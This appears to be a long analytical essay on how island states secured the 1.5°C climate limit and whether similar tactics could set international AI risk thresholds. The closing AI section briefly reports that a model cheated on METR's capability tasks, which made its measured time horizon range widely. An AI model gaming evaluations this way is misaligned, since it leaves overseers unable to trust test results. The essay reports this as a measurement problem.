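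Six years later, in Paris, ministers made the same argument. Denis Lowe, the environment minister of Barbados, said he had not come for a sympathy vote. In his view, leaving out 1.5°C, or including it only as a token, would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist. It was sensible of Lowe to claim a right instead of asking for sympathy, because other governments could decline a favour without doing anything wrong, but owed him a reason if they denied a right.

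A diplomat told the Washington Post that officials from Antigua and Barbuda spoke of an "existential threat" in closed meetings as well as public ones. The diplomat said islanders had made similar appeals for years, but this time African, European and even some American delegates expressed sympathy. Ahmed Sareer, the Maldives' ambassador to the UN, told the Post that if the sea rose high enough, it would wipe out a culture and language with 3,000 years of history. That loss makes it harder to reply that rich countries could simply pay for the islanders to live somewhere else.

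### Why it was costly to say no

A stronger government that disagrees with a moral claim can usually ignore it. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) tries to explain why this sometimes fails, using the European Union's decision to open membership talks with the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Among the 12 members at the start of the 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment, and several others expected to lose subsidies, markets or influence. The applicants had almost no leverage. The EU accounted for about 40–65% of most applicants' trade, while the applicants accounted for no more than 5% of EU members' external trade on average. The applicants first received association agreements with no promise of membership, which is roughly what their bargaining power would predict. In June 1993, however, EU leaders agreed that the applicants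 would become members.

Schimmelfennig attributes the change to "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. Put as a sequence, it works like this:

1. Governments publicly support a general principle, either because they believe in it or because doing so is cheap and looks good. Western European leaders had presented their community for decades as open to all of democratic Europe.
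2. Following the principle becomes expensive. After 1989 there were new democracies that wanted to join.
3. Somebody points out in public that the governments' behaviour doesn't match their principle.
4. Governments that sincerely hold the principle feel ashamed. The rest worry about their reputation, because other members will take their future arguments less seriously.
5. They stop opposing the demand openly, although their interests have not changed.

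This is called rhetorical entrapment. Schimmelfennig stresses that it silences opponents without persuading them. Opponents can still avoid it by playing the principle down, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies, or appealing to a competing principle. The clearer the original principle, the harder these moves are.

In the UN climate convention, governments had already promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. If 2°C would destroy Tuvalu, a delegate in Paris who wanted to keep 2°C as the only limit could hardly say in public that this was not dangerous, or that the danger didn't count. He could dispute the forecast, call 1.5°C unachievable, or appeal to the right of poor countries to develop. The appeal to development had weight, since the convention itself protects economic development, and India often used the language of equity. This is probably one reason the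 islands' argument embarrassed European governments more than Asian ones.

Some of what happened in Paris fits the theory well. The United States reportedly kept resisting 1.5°C in private after joining the High Ambition Coalition, as one would expect of a government that had stopped objecting in public without changing its mind. But Schimmelfennig developed the theory for the EU, whose members deal with each other constantly and share fairly specific values. The UN is a much looser community, so shame should have less effect there. The evidence is also hard to interpret, as he admits about his own case, because the main sign of entrapment is silence on a particular point, and diplomats keep quiet for many reasons.

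Genovese (2020) argues in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations* that weak states depend on strong ones for their moral authority, and that leaders of strong states concede power to them when the islands' vulnerability connects with domestic debates about global justice. If so, an argument that persuades a German minister may have no effect on a government that faces no such debate. Saudi Arabia objected to 1.5°C in Paris even after many other governments had come to support it.

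### Were the words simply cheap?

A sceptic would say that the large emitters gave way because the wording required little of them. The treaty left each government to choose its own emission cuts, so nobody had to close a power station because of the lower limit. On this view, the islands' speeches gave the emitters a flattering explanation for an easy concession. Copenhagen supports the sceptic, since Nasheed kept the 1.5°C limit in play there but got very little with it.

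However, a Chinese delegate fought to delete the 1.5°C wording in 2009, and Saudi Arabia opposed it in 2015, which would be hard to explain if such wording had no effect. Diplomats know that others will quote a text later. The EU's history shows how old statements can put pressure on those who made them. During the Cold War, its leaders could say that all the peoples of Europe were welcome without having to admit the countries behind the Iron Curtain, which couldn't apply. Once those countries could apply, the old speeches helped their case. Rhetorical entrapment usually starts with statements that speakers don't yet have to act on, so the lack of an immediate obligation isn't much evidence against it.

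Holding governments to their words can also build support for the wrong target. After Copenhagen, 141 countries signed on to the Accord and its 2°C goal, according to Common Dreams, and many climate campaigners then organised around 2°C. The writer and campaigner Naomi Klein called it a very dangerous target for many communities, but valued it because it implied a global carbon budget. Organising around 2°C was reasonable for people who wanted to use what leaders had already accepted, but it also meant that by the autumn of 2015, press reports on the coming conference often left out 1.5°C.

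Political scientists disagree about how well shame still works. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), the contributors mostly support Schimmelfennig's theory but want clearer limits on where it applies. Sandra Lavenex describes an "organised hypocrisy" in which governments keep invoking their norms but act independently of them, as she thinks the EU has done with refugees from outside Europe. The term also fits a government that endorses the 1.5°C limit while approving new oil fields. Thomas Risse worries about authoritarians and populists who reject the norms altogether, but notes that even they must justify themselves to audiences at home and abroad.

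Scholars also disagree about how much of the Paris result the moral argument explains. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2019) attributes the 1.5°C goal mainly to the Structured Expert Dialogue of 2013–2015. *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) gives more credit to the islands' moral claims and coalitions, which helped them secure a surprisingly large part of their agenda even at Copenhagen.

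Both explanations are probably needed. The islands' argument was much the same in 2009 and 2015, so it can't explain by itself why 1.5°C moved from a promise of review into the treaty's main goal. But a finding that 2°C would be much worse for atolls matters only to people who already think atolls count. Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, told the Washington Post that "science and morality" together had brought 1.5°C as far as it had come.

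### What the judges made of 1.5°C

Courts have since made the words somewhat more expensive. Tuvalu and other island states set up a commission that asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what governments must do about climate change under the UN's 1982 convention on the oceans. The tribunal gave its advisory opinion on 21 May 2024. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as a form of marine pollution, which states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control. Those measures can vary with a country's capabilities, but governments should take the 1.5°C goal into account when they choose them, as IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* explains. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development.)

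The duty of due diligence requires a state to make a serious effort, but not to guarantee the result. The judges set a "stringent" standard because the harm could be serious and irreversible. They also required states to apply the precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious threat before the science is certain. Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* points out that these duties go beyond a state's commitments under the Paris Agreement. The tribunal did not consider what should happen to states that fail to meet their duties, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*.

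The UN General Assembly put that further question to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The request, which *ICJ Advisory Opinion* reprints, asked about the legal consequences for states that cause significant harm. It singled out small island developing states among the victims, which made the survival argument part of the question itself.

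The ICJ answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It considered 1.5°C to be the primary agreed temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, and noted that even 1.5°C is not considered safe, according to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*. This is a stronger reading than the treaty's own wording suggests, since Article 2.1(a) puts "well below 2 °C" first. The judges relied partly on decisions from later climate conferences, at which governments had put more emphasis on 1.5°C. So declarations that may have seemed cheap at the time affected how the Court read the treaty. On the duties of states, the main points were:

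- States must prevent significant harm to the climate, and they owe this duty to the international community as a whole, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *A landmark climate verdict*.
- The duty doesn't come only from climate treaties. Some high-emitting countries had argued that the treaties took precedence, and the Court rejected this, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).
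- People and countries that suffer harm may be entitled to reparations, as Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report.

IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* concludes that the 1.5°C target is legally binding. However, the opinion itself is not formally binding, as Global Relay's *ICJ opinion signals climate obligations at a crossroads* notes, although it has legal and moral weight. A duty to make a serious effort towards 1.5°C is also different from a duty to stay below it. Still, a government that wants to dismiss the target now has to answer the Court's opinion as well as Tuvalu's arguments.

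Island governments soon began to cite the opinion. Jamaica Gleaner's *AOSIS, LDCs insist on 1.5 degrees goal* (2025) reports that in September 2025 AOSIS and the LDCs said the ICJ had confirmed a legal duty to align with 1.5°C, and called that limit "a red line" rather than a negotiating position. A year later the UN Environment Programme published a report on overshoot, meaning warming that passes a limit and later comes back below it. AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) responded by citing the Court again and rejecting any reading of the report as a reason to give up the goal.

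### Testing the premises on AI

The islands' argument that they had done little to cause the problem carries over to AI fairly easily. A state without frontier developers has not trained the dangerous models or licensed the companies that do. Its citizens may use and pay for the models, but islanders also burn oil, and nobody thought this weakened their case very much. However, the islands could point to warming that others had already caused, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast, so there is less past harm for anyone to be responsible for.

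The third premise also holds. A small country could ban advanced AI within its borders and still be exposed to a cyberattack or an engineered virus from abroad. It could reduce the damage with better defences, as an atoll can to some extent against the sea, but it cannot control how dangerous the models become.

The island states' argument is hard to apply to AI because it relied on their distinct exposure. If an AI catastrophe would strike everyone, a government that hosts frontier developers can say that its own citizens face the same danger and that it has judged the risk worth taking. No large emitter could give Nasheed that answer. It is much less embarrassing than saying that someone else's country may disappear, though it is still weak, because citizens of other countries never agreed to the gamble and may get less of the profit.

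Countries' unequal ability to recover could restore part of the premise. Some have weak cyber defences, and a country with few hospital beds and no vaccine factory would probably suffer more from the same engineered pandemic. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of COVID-19 vaccine, while rich countries were already offering boosters. Poor countries could therefore say that developers' governments are setting a risk level with their own hospitals in mind. This argument would be about unequal harm rather than extinction, and it would need evidence for particular countries and threats.

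The most prominent recent campaign on AI thresholds has not taken this route. On 22 September 2025, the day AOSIS and the LDCs issued their statement about 1.5°C, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They want to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control over AI systems.

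More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations had signed the Global Call when it launched. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and some employees of frontier developers, such as the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. None signed on behalf of a government. AOSIS spoke for states that could name what they would lose, while the signatories speak for humanity in general. Their claim is broader and may well be correct, but it gives no state a special right to an answer.

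The Global Call uses something like rhetorical entrapment. Its signatories want the red lines to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. But the government statements available for this are weak. In the Bletchley declaration, agreed at a summit in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not promise to prevent that harm, whereas in 1992 governments promised to prevent dangerous climate change. A small state can quote the declaration to the United States or China, but either could refuse a threshold without contradicting itself.

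### A duty to take precautions?

Existing law might already oblige states to regulate AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that it does, because AI might cause human extinction. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, and that many experts who warn of the danger do not think it likely. It relies on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when harm could be serious and irreversible. The paper then combines the principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. If both steps succeed, a government that leaves frontier developers unregulated is already breaking the law, even without a new treaty.

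Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. The United States has long resisted treating it as a general rule of law. The tribunal's 2024 opinion helps their case because it made precaution part of due diligence. But the judges were applying an existing marine pollution treaty to a danger that scientists had studied for decades. A court considering extinction from AI would have no such treaty to apply and no decades of research to rely on.

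Another objection, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that a strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulation creates risks too. A strict AI threshold, for example, might delay a medicine that would have saved many lives. Druzin and colleagues have a reasonable reply when the risk is extinction, since no one could correct the mistake afterwards. That reply is less persuasive for the smaller catastrophes that a cyber threshold is meant to prevent.

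Another problem is that a state's human rights duties mainly concern people within its own territory or control, so the right to life may oblige the United States to protect Californians but not people in Vanuatu. The older duty not to let one's territory become a source of serious harm to other states seems more useful to outsiders. The ICJ applied the underlying idea to naval mines in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, and later relied on a version of the duty on climate change. It is unclear whether the duty covers a company's AI model.

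States without frontier AI developers could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice. The Assembly decides by vote, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. Even a favourable opinion would probably leave the risk threshold undecided, because governments have not agreed on one. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court could use 1.5°C to specify what the general duty to prevent harm required because governments had already agreed on that limit.

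## How a scientific review strengthened the case for a lower limit

The official evidence changed between Copenhagen and Paris, while the islands' moral argument stayed nearly the same. In those six years governments reviewed the 2°C goal, and the review's terms required them to consider 1.5°C as well. AOSIS secured those terms at Cancún in 2010, when it accepted 2°C for the time being.

### A review that had to consider 1.5°C

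The Cancún decision required the review to assess whether the 2°C goal was adequate for preventing dangerous climate change and how much progress governments had made towards it. Governments also had to consider strengthening the goal, "including in relation to a temperature rise of 1.5 °C", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

Because the review's terms named 1.5°C, scientists had to describe a world at that level of warming. If they couldn't, the gap would go on record as a reason for more research. If governments had asked only whether 2°C was adequate, experts could have replied that it was far better than the 4°C the world was heading towards, and the review might have ended there.

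The timing also helped. The review had to finish in 2015, and in 2011 governments set the same deadline for a new treaty. They also wrote that the review's outcome "shall" inform the treaty negotiations. A legal adviser from the UN secretariat later told delegates that "shall" was a strong mandate, according to *2013-2015 Review* (Chiew, 2015), a day-by-day account for the advocacy group Third World Network.

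AOSIS took a risk with this arrangement, because the review could have confirmed 2°C and made the question much harder to reopen. The islands had some reason for confidence, since the Potsdam scientists had already studied what 2°C would mean for them. But they had no guarantee that governments would act on the findings, or even agree on what they were.

### How the dialogue worked

At Doha in 2012, governments created the Structured Expert Dialogue to support the review. AOSIS had proposed such a body, as its spokesperson from Trinidad and Tobago later reminded other delegates. The dialogue met in four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, alongside the regular climate talks, and every government could attend.

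More than 70 experts took part in the dialogue, including 30 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research. Fifty-three of the experts gave 60 presentations, and delegates asked about 260 questions and received over 330 answers. Zou Ji of China and Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland co-facilitated the dialogue and wrote its final report, so the report was hard to dismiss as the islands' own document.

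The format suited small delegations because one delegate, without staff or a research budget, could question a leading scientist and have the answer entered in the UN's records. At the session in Lima in December 2014, several delegates did this deliberately, citing a page and chapter of an IPCC report, reading out a sentence and asking its author to confirm it. Singapore used a question to record that some risks were already catastrophic in its region, although the IPCC rated them as only moderate globally. Ethiopia made a similar point about Africa.

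All of this was already public, but diplomats could more easily ignore a chapter of an IPCC report than an answer given to their own meeting.

Chris Field of the IPCC told the opening session that nobody can define dangerous warming without value judgements that go beyond science. He said governments would have to choose which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability, and for whom. The choice of probability alone could matter a great deal. For example, the dialogue's report included an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the world could emit in total and still have a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C. A government that planned around that total was also accepting a chance of up to one in three that warming would exceed 2°C.

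### A line on a diagram

While the dialogue was under way, governments were also arguing over how the IPCC should present its evidence. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summaries line by line. At Yokohama in March 2014, they considered a diagram called the "burning embers", in which columns change colour as warming raises risks from moderate to high and very high.

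Their first dispute was about where the temperature scale should begin. The draft measured warming from the average for 1986–2005, which left out the 0.61°C of warming that had already occurred. St Lucia, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia insisted on a second scale that started from pre-industrial times, and the authors added it.

The draft also had dotted lines across the columns at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for another at 1.5°C, arguing that it would be highly relevant to policy. Dominica, Jamaica, Tuvalu, Cuba, Mali, France and later Germany supported the request. Opponents replied that a line at 1.5°C would prescribe a policy, which the IPCC is not allowed to do. Some authors and governments proposed a line at every half degree as a compromise, but others rejected it. Governments eventually approved the diagram without any lines.

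The opponents had a sound principle but applied it unevenly. A line at 2°C favoured a policy at least as much as one at 1.5°C, and it was in the draft because governments had already chosen 2°C. Leaving out every line was consistent, but readers could no longer see at a glance how the risks differed between the two limits.

Governments had a similar argument in Copenhagen that October over the IPCC's overall summary of its findings. They had asked for a two-page box of information relevant to the convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference. Several then objected to an explicit mention of 1.5°C, and the final document omitted the box. By the end of 2014, the Structured Expert Dialogue was probably the islands' best remaining official setting for getting the two limits compared.

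### From a guardrail to a defence line

Until the review, many governments had treated 2°C as a "guardrail", with warming safe up to that point and dangerous beyond it. But the experts' evidence showed that at 0.85°C, climate change had already affected every region, and some of its effects exceeded many people's capacity to adapt. At 2°C, coral reefs and Arctic sea ice would be at high risk, the sea might eventually rise by more than a metre, and people with few means of adapting would face very high risks.

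Zou and Fischlin therefore proposed calling 2°C a "defence line" instead, an upper limit that governments should defend stringently while recognising that less warming would be better. With this change, a government that wanted a lower limit no longer had to prove that 2°C crossed a boundary between safety and danger. If every tenth of a degree does some harm, governments that favour a 2°C limit have to explain why they would not aim lower.

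However, this reasoning would support 1.4°C or 1°C just as well as 1.5°C, until the cost of going lower becomes too great.

The dialogue's report highlighted ten key messages, and the tenth dealt with 1.5°C directly. It described the science on 1.5°C as "less robust" than the science on 2°C, so that comparing the two remained difficult. The experts had identified some likely benefits of the lower limit:

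- Most species on land and at sea could keep pace with the changing climate.
- Up to half of coral reefs might survive.
- Sea-level rise might stay below one metre.
- Farmers would have more scope to adapt, which matters particularly in parts of Africa.

The co-facilitators weighed these against higher costs, heavier reliance on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and a larger temporary overshoot. IPCC experts had also warned that some of the necessary policies could slow poverty reduction. Nobody knew whether the risks would rise gradually or jump at some point between 1.5°C and 2°C.

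Given this uncertainty, Zou and Fischlin suggested that governments "may wish to take a precautionary route" and aim as far below 2°C as possible. They did not claim that science required a 1.5°C limit or that 1.5°C was safe. But their message included keeping warming "well below 2 °C", a phrase the Paris Agreement used seven months later.

Many delegates read the advice as an endorsement of 1.5°C, according to *Saudi Arabia blocks drive to tighten global warming cap* (2015). That reading overstated the advice. The UN secretariat was more guarded when it announced the report. UNFCCC's *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released* (2015) explains that views from the dialogue do not take precedence over the IPCC's assessment, which governments had formally accepted.

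Evidence on 1.5°C was thin, partly because researchers had concentrated on 2°C. They had done so largely because governments had chosen that limit, and the lack of studies then counted against the lower one. The IPCC had compared risks at 2°C and 4°C, and had organised many of its projections by emissions scenario rather than by temperature. When delegates asked for more detail about 1.5°C, an expert answered that few studies existed and that the IPCC had already used them. The scientists therefore used projections for about 2030–2040 as a rough guide to a world at 1.5°C.

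### Six months of obstruction

In June 2015, delegates met in Bonn to decide what to pass on from the review to the Paris conference. AOSIS, the LDCs, the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Australia were among those who wanted a draft decision with substantive findings. Saudi Arabia, supported by China and India, wanted only a procedural note. The United States and Brazil wanted something in between.

The Saudi delegate argued mostly about procedure. The rules required the delegates in Bonn to "report" to the conference, which the Saudi delegate said did not include summarising, synthesising or drawing conclusions. The secretariat's legal adviser had already told the meeting that delegates could choose the form of their report. On the last day of informal talks, the Saudi delegation asked for a break to consult lawyers about the word "report", but the adviser had just left the room. Saudi Arabia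 and China also refused to call the dialogue's report "final" or "factual", although governments had used both words when they commissioned it. AOSIS offered to drop both words.

After two weeks, including one six-hour session, the delegates agreed on two paragraphs. UNFCCC's *The 2013–2015 review* (2015) records only that they had begun to consider the dialogue's report and would continue in Paris.

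Saudi Arabia also objected on substance, arguing that endorsing 1.5°C and calling for more research on it would imply that 2°C was inadequate, which broke the rules of the negotiation. This is a weak argument, because the Cancún decision had expressly included the question of whether 2°C was adequate. Other delegates suspected economic self-interest, since even 2°C would require leaving most fossil fuel reserves in the ground. Chiew's *2013-2015 review* reports that some countries raised a more reasonable worry about picking and choosing among the dialogue's findings, since ten short messages could cover only a selection of more than 180 pages of presentations and discussion.

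The same quarrel resumed in Paris. On 1 December, Saudi Arabia, Oman and China resisted clear conclusions, according to *1.5* (2015) by Climate Action Network, an alliance of campaign groups that supported the lower limit. The network's *Unstructured Indecision* (2015) reports that by the end of the week a draft still contained three options on whether to strengthen the goal, and that Saudi Arabia objected to sending it on at all. An anonymous island negotiator quoted in *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015) blamed India as well, and called the lack of any outcome completely unacceptable.

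The French presidency of the conference then took over the issue and proposed a decision on 12 December. The text, printed in UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015), took note of the dialogue and its ten messages and restated the long-term goal in the treaty's new wording. The obstruction had kept the findings out of the official conclusions for six months, but they still reached the final decision.

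It is hard to tell how much the review contributed to the result. "Takes note" is cautious language, and governments had settled the temperature goal in a wider bargain by 12 December, so the French text may have justified a decision they had reached for other reasons. But Saudi Arabia spent months opposing the report, so it very likely considered the report a threat. The review also gave European governments a respectable reason to move from the 2°C limit they had promoted since 1996.

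### The special report of 2018

In the first week at Paris, oil-exporting countries argued that there was too little research to show how the world could stay below 1.5°C. Negotiators responded by proposing that the IPCC write a report on the subject, and the final decision invited it to produce one in 2018. This suited both sides, because sceptical governments could expect scientists to show how hard the limit would be to meet, and the islands could expect them to show what an extra half a degree of warming would destroy.

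Many climate scientists had not expected 1.5°C to appear in the treaty, Carbon Brief (2015) noted. Joeri Rogelj, a climate modeller who had contributed to the review, said at the time that it would be very hard, if not impossible, to stay below 1.5°C throughout the century. Prothom Alo's *Dreaming the impossible dream*, a news agency report, quotes him and adds that he later became a lead author of the IPCC's report. According to CICERO's *Introducing 1.5*, the historian Hélène Guillemot identified three difficulties for the report's authors: few studies existed and there was little time to produce more, governments would examine every line for its diplomatic consequences, and many researchers found the target itself problematic.

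The result was the IPCC's *Global warming of 1.5°C*, whose full title also covers emission pathways, sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty. It appeared in October 2018. These are some of the main differences that its authors found between the two limits:

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | a further 70–90% decline | more than 99% lost |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | roughly 26–77 cm | about 10 cm more |
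| People exposed to the risks of a higher sea | | up to 10 million more |
| People exposed to climate risks and prone to poverty by 2050 | | up to several hundred million more |
| Summers with no Arctic sea ice | about one in a century | at least one in a decade |

The islands now had much better evidence that half a degree mattered, but the report also made 1.5°C look more dangerous than before. In 2015 the experts had hoped that up to half of coral reefs might survive at that level. Three years later the IPCC expected only 10–30% to survive. For a country that depends on its reefs, 1.5°C would still be a disaster, though clearly a lesser one than 2°C.

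The report also found that meeting the limit would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments had agreed to pursue 1.5°C before they had these figures, and NewClimate, a research institute, suspected that many policymakers had not understood what they were agreeing to in Paris.

When governments discussed the report at the climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the islands and most other countries wanted to "welcome" it. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The difference was symbolic, but welcoming a report suggests that governments accept its findings and might act on them, while noting it commits them to nothing. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which avoided taking a position on its findings.

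Saudi Arabia raised the report's scientific uncertainties again in Bonn in June 2019. One draft referred to knowledge gaps that "hamper" decision-making, according to Down To Earth's *The 50th United Nations Bonn Climate Change Conference didn’t include key findings*. Delegates left the report's key findings out of the conclusions. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, told Euronews (2019) that the omission could not stop the science from influencing governments, businesses and the public. He was largely right, since companies and governments soon began adopting the report's 2030 and 2050 milestones.

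### Is 1.5°C a scientific number?

A commentator on the 2018 report argued in The Conversation that politicians had effectively chosen a limit in 2015 and then asked scientists to underpin it, although politicians have often cited climate science as the source of their temperature goals. The commentator also wondered why, if climate scientists now felt so strongly that 2°C was too high, they had waited to be asked.

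Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, describe a "political calibration" in which climate science and climate politics continually adjust to each other. In the case of 1.5°C, it went roughly like this:

1. The islands and their allies put the number into the negotiations for political reasons.
2. The review found some support for it in the existing research, although the research was thin.
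3. Governments adopted it in Paris and asked the IPCC to study it.
4. Researchers produced the missing studies, and the IPCC assessed them.
5. Campaigners and governments then cited the IPCC as the reason for holding to 1.5°C.

*Navigating the political* (2022) finds a similar sequence among researchers who model how the world could cut emissions. Their models made the goal look attainable on paper, and became relevant to governments because they addressed it. The modellers also faced an awkward choice between supplying what the policy process needed and sticking to what they considered realistic.

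Governments chose the question, but they did not dictate the IPCC's answer, and the projected coral losses at 1.5°C were worse than the islands had hoped. The choice of question did affect which limit the IPCC assessed. If the islands had campaigned for 1.2°C, the IPCC might well have written a report on that limit, and would probably have found it safer than 1.5°C and harder to achieve.

So scientists can estimate what happens at 1.5°C, but making it the limit is a political choice. The same is true of 2°C, which had gained a scientific reputation in much the same way. Some scholars think the fight over 1.5°C has weakened the authority of science in the negotiations, and they regret this. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, sees a benefit in "politics first" because it has given more power to the people most at risk. Both effects seem real, and the islands had good reason to prefer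 an open political argument, in which they could object that a limit had been set without regard for them.

### Half a degree in years of emissions

Temperature suits this kind of bargaining unusually well. The IPCC found that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. With this relation, a delegate can estimate what any change in the limit would cost in emissions. Using a figure from the dialogue's report, the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C works out as follows:

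1. The world can emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in total and have a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C, if carbon dioxide is the only cause of warming.
2. On a straight line, that is 500 billion tonnes of carbon for each degree.
3. Half a degree therefore corresponds to 250 billion tonnes of carbon.
4. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this equals roughly 917 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.
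5. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including emissions from clearing forests. At that rate, half a degree is worth about 22 years.

The answer is the approximate size of the gap between the two limits, not the time left before either of them. Other gases add to the warming, and the dialogue's report lowers the total to about 790 billion tonnes of carbon to allow for them, which shortens the gap to about 17 years. The IPCC's central estimate from 2021, 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, gives a gap of about 26 years. These estimates are still close enough to rule out a gap of six months or two centuries.

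Negotiators can also settle on a limit between the two. A tenth of a degree corresponds to a little over four years of emissions, so a compromise at 1.75°C would have given each side about 11 of the 22 years. An oil exporter could estimate how much less oil it would sell, and an atoll nation could ask scientists how much higher the sea would rise. Both could use the same arithmetic even if they strongly disagreed about the limit.

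Experts told delegates that a temperature limit by itself could miss ocean acidification, and that sea-level rise depends partly on how early emissions fall. In Lima, Brazil questioned whether temperature was the only measure worth considering. The co-facilitators replied in their report that extra limits would only reinforce the case for urgent cuts. Temperature was a good enough measure because the main dangers all increased with it.

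### AI has no temperature

AI researchers have nothing comparable. One of the best-known measures of general ability is the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because of how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

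If governments had agreed to require special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on the lowest figure and at more than four times the threshold on the middle one. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Climate negotiators would have faced the same problem if scientists had told them that the world had warmed by half a degree, three degrees or twelve, depending on how they calculated it.

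Better tests may narrow this range, but the time horizon still won't measure danger. It mostly reflects how well models handle software and research tasks, while danger also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Training compute is much easier to measure, but a threshold based on it soon goes out of date.

A review may not need a single number, though. Even the IPCC had none for harm. It had a reliable scale for the cause, temperature, but relied on experts to assess the consequences, using explicit criteria to rate risks as moderate, high or very high. Experts could make a similar table for AI, with kinds of catastrophe down the side and levels of ability across the top. For cyberattacks, the columns might be OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical. Governments could then compare what might go wrong if developers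 had to stop at the lower level or could continue to the higher one. But they could not calculate a compromise between the two levels, as they could with 1.75°C between 1.5°C and 2°C.

### Who has the evidence

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without help from oil companies. The dialogue's report, for instance, shows the rise in global temperature in three separate datasets. In AI, the frontier developers hold most of the important evidence, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards, the full results of their own tests and records of how people misuse their products. Outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute see some of this before a model's release, but largely on terms that the developers have agreed to.

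Two international bodies now assess the evidence that is public:

- The International AI Safety Report began as an initiative of the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, with an advisory panel of members that over 30 countries and several international organisations have nominated. They assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage them, but they do not recommend policies.
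- The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. Every year they are to produce a summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

Either body could describe existing thresholds and report evidence on whether models are approaching them, but neither has a mandate to compare a stricter threshold with a looser one. The Cancún decision required that comparison for 1.5°C and 2°C.

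The rule against prescribing policy need not prevent such a comparison. The IPCC works under much the same rule. In 2014 some governments used it to keep a 1.5°C line off a diagram, but in 2018 the IPCC published a report comparing 1.5°C with 2°C because governments had asked for one. States without frontier AI developers could press for a similar request to the UN panel. The request would need to name two levels of AI ability, ask what harm each would allow, and set a deadline for the answer. Unlike the islands, however, these states have no treaty negotiation that would have to take account of the result.

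Speed would be a problem for an AI panel. The IPCC took almost three years to deliver its special report, and the climate system did not change much during that time. AI developers can replace their best models several times in that period, so a panel that relies on published research would often describe models that hardly anyone still uses. A yearly report would be better, but it would still be slow.

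The findings might also disappoint the states that had asked for them. When the dialogue met, nobody had lived in a world at 1.5°C or at 2°C. But some released models may have already passed a strict AI threshold, so experts could look at what people had done with them. That evidence could be stronger than anything the islands had in 2015. If several years had gone by without a catastrophe, however, developers would cite that as proof that the strict threshold was unnecessary. They would have a point, although a few years is too short a time to learn much about the risk of rare disasters.

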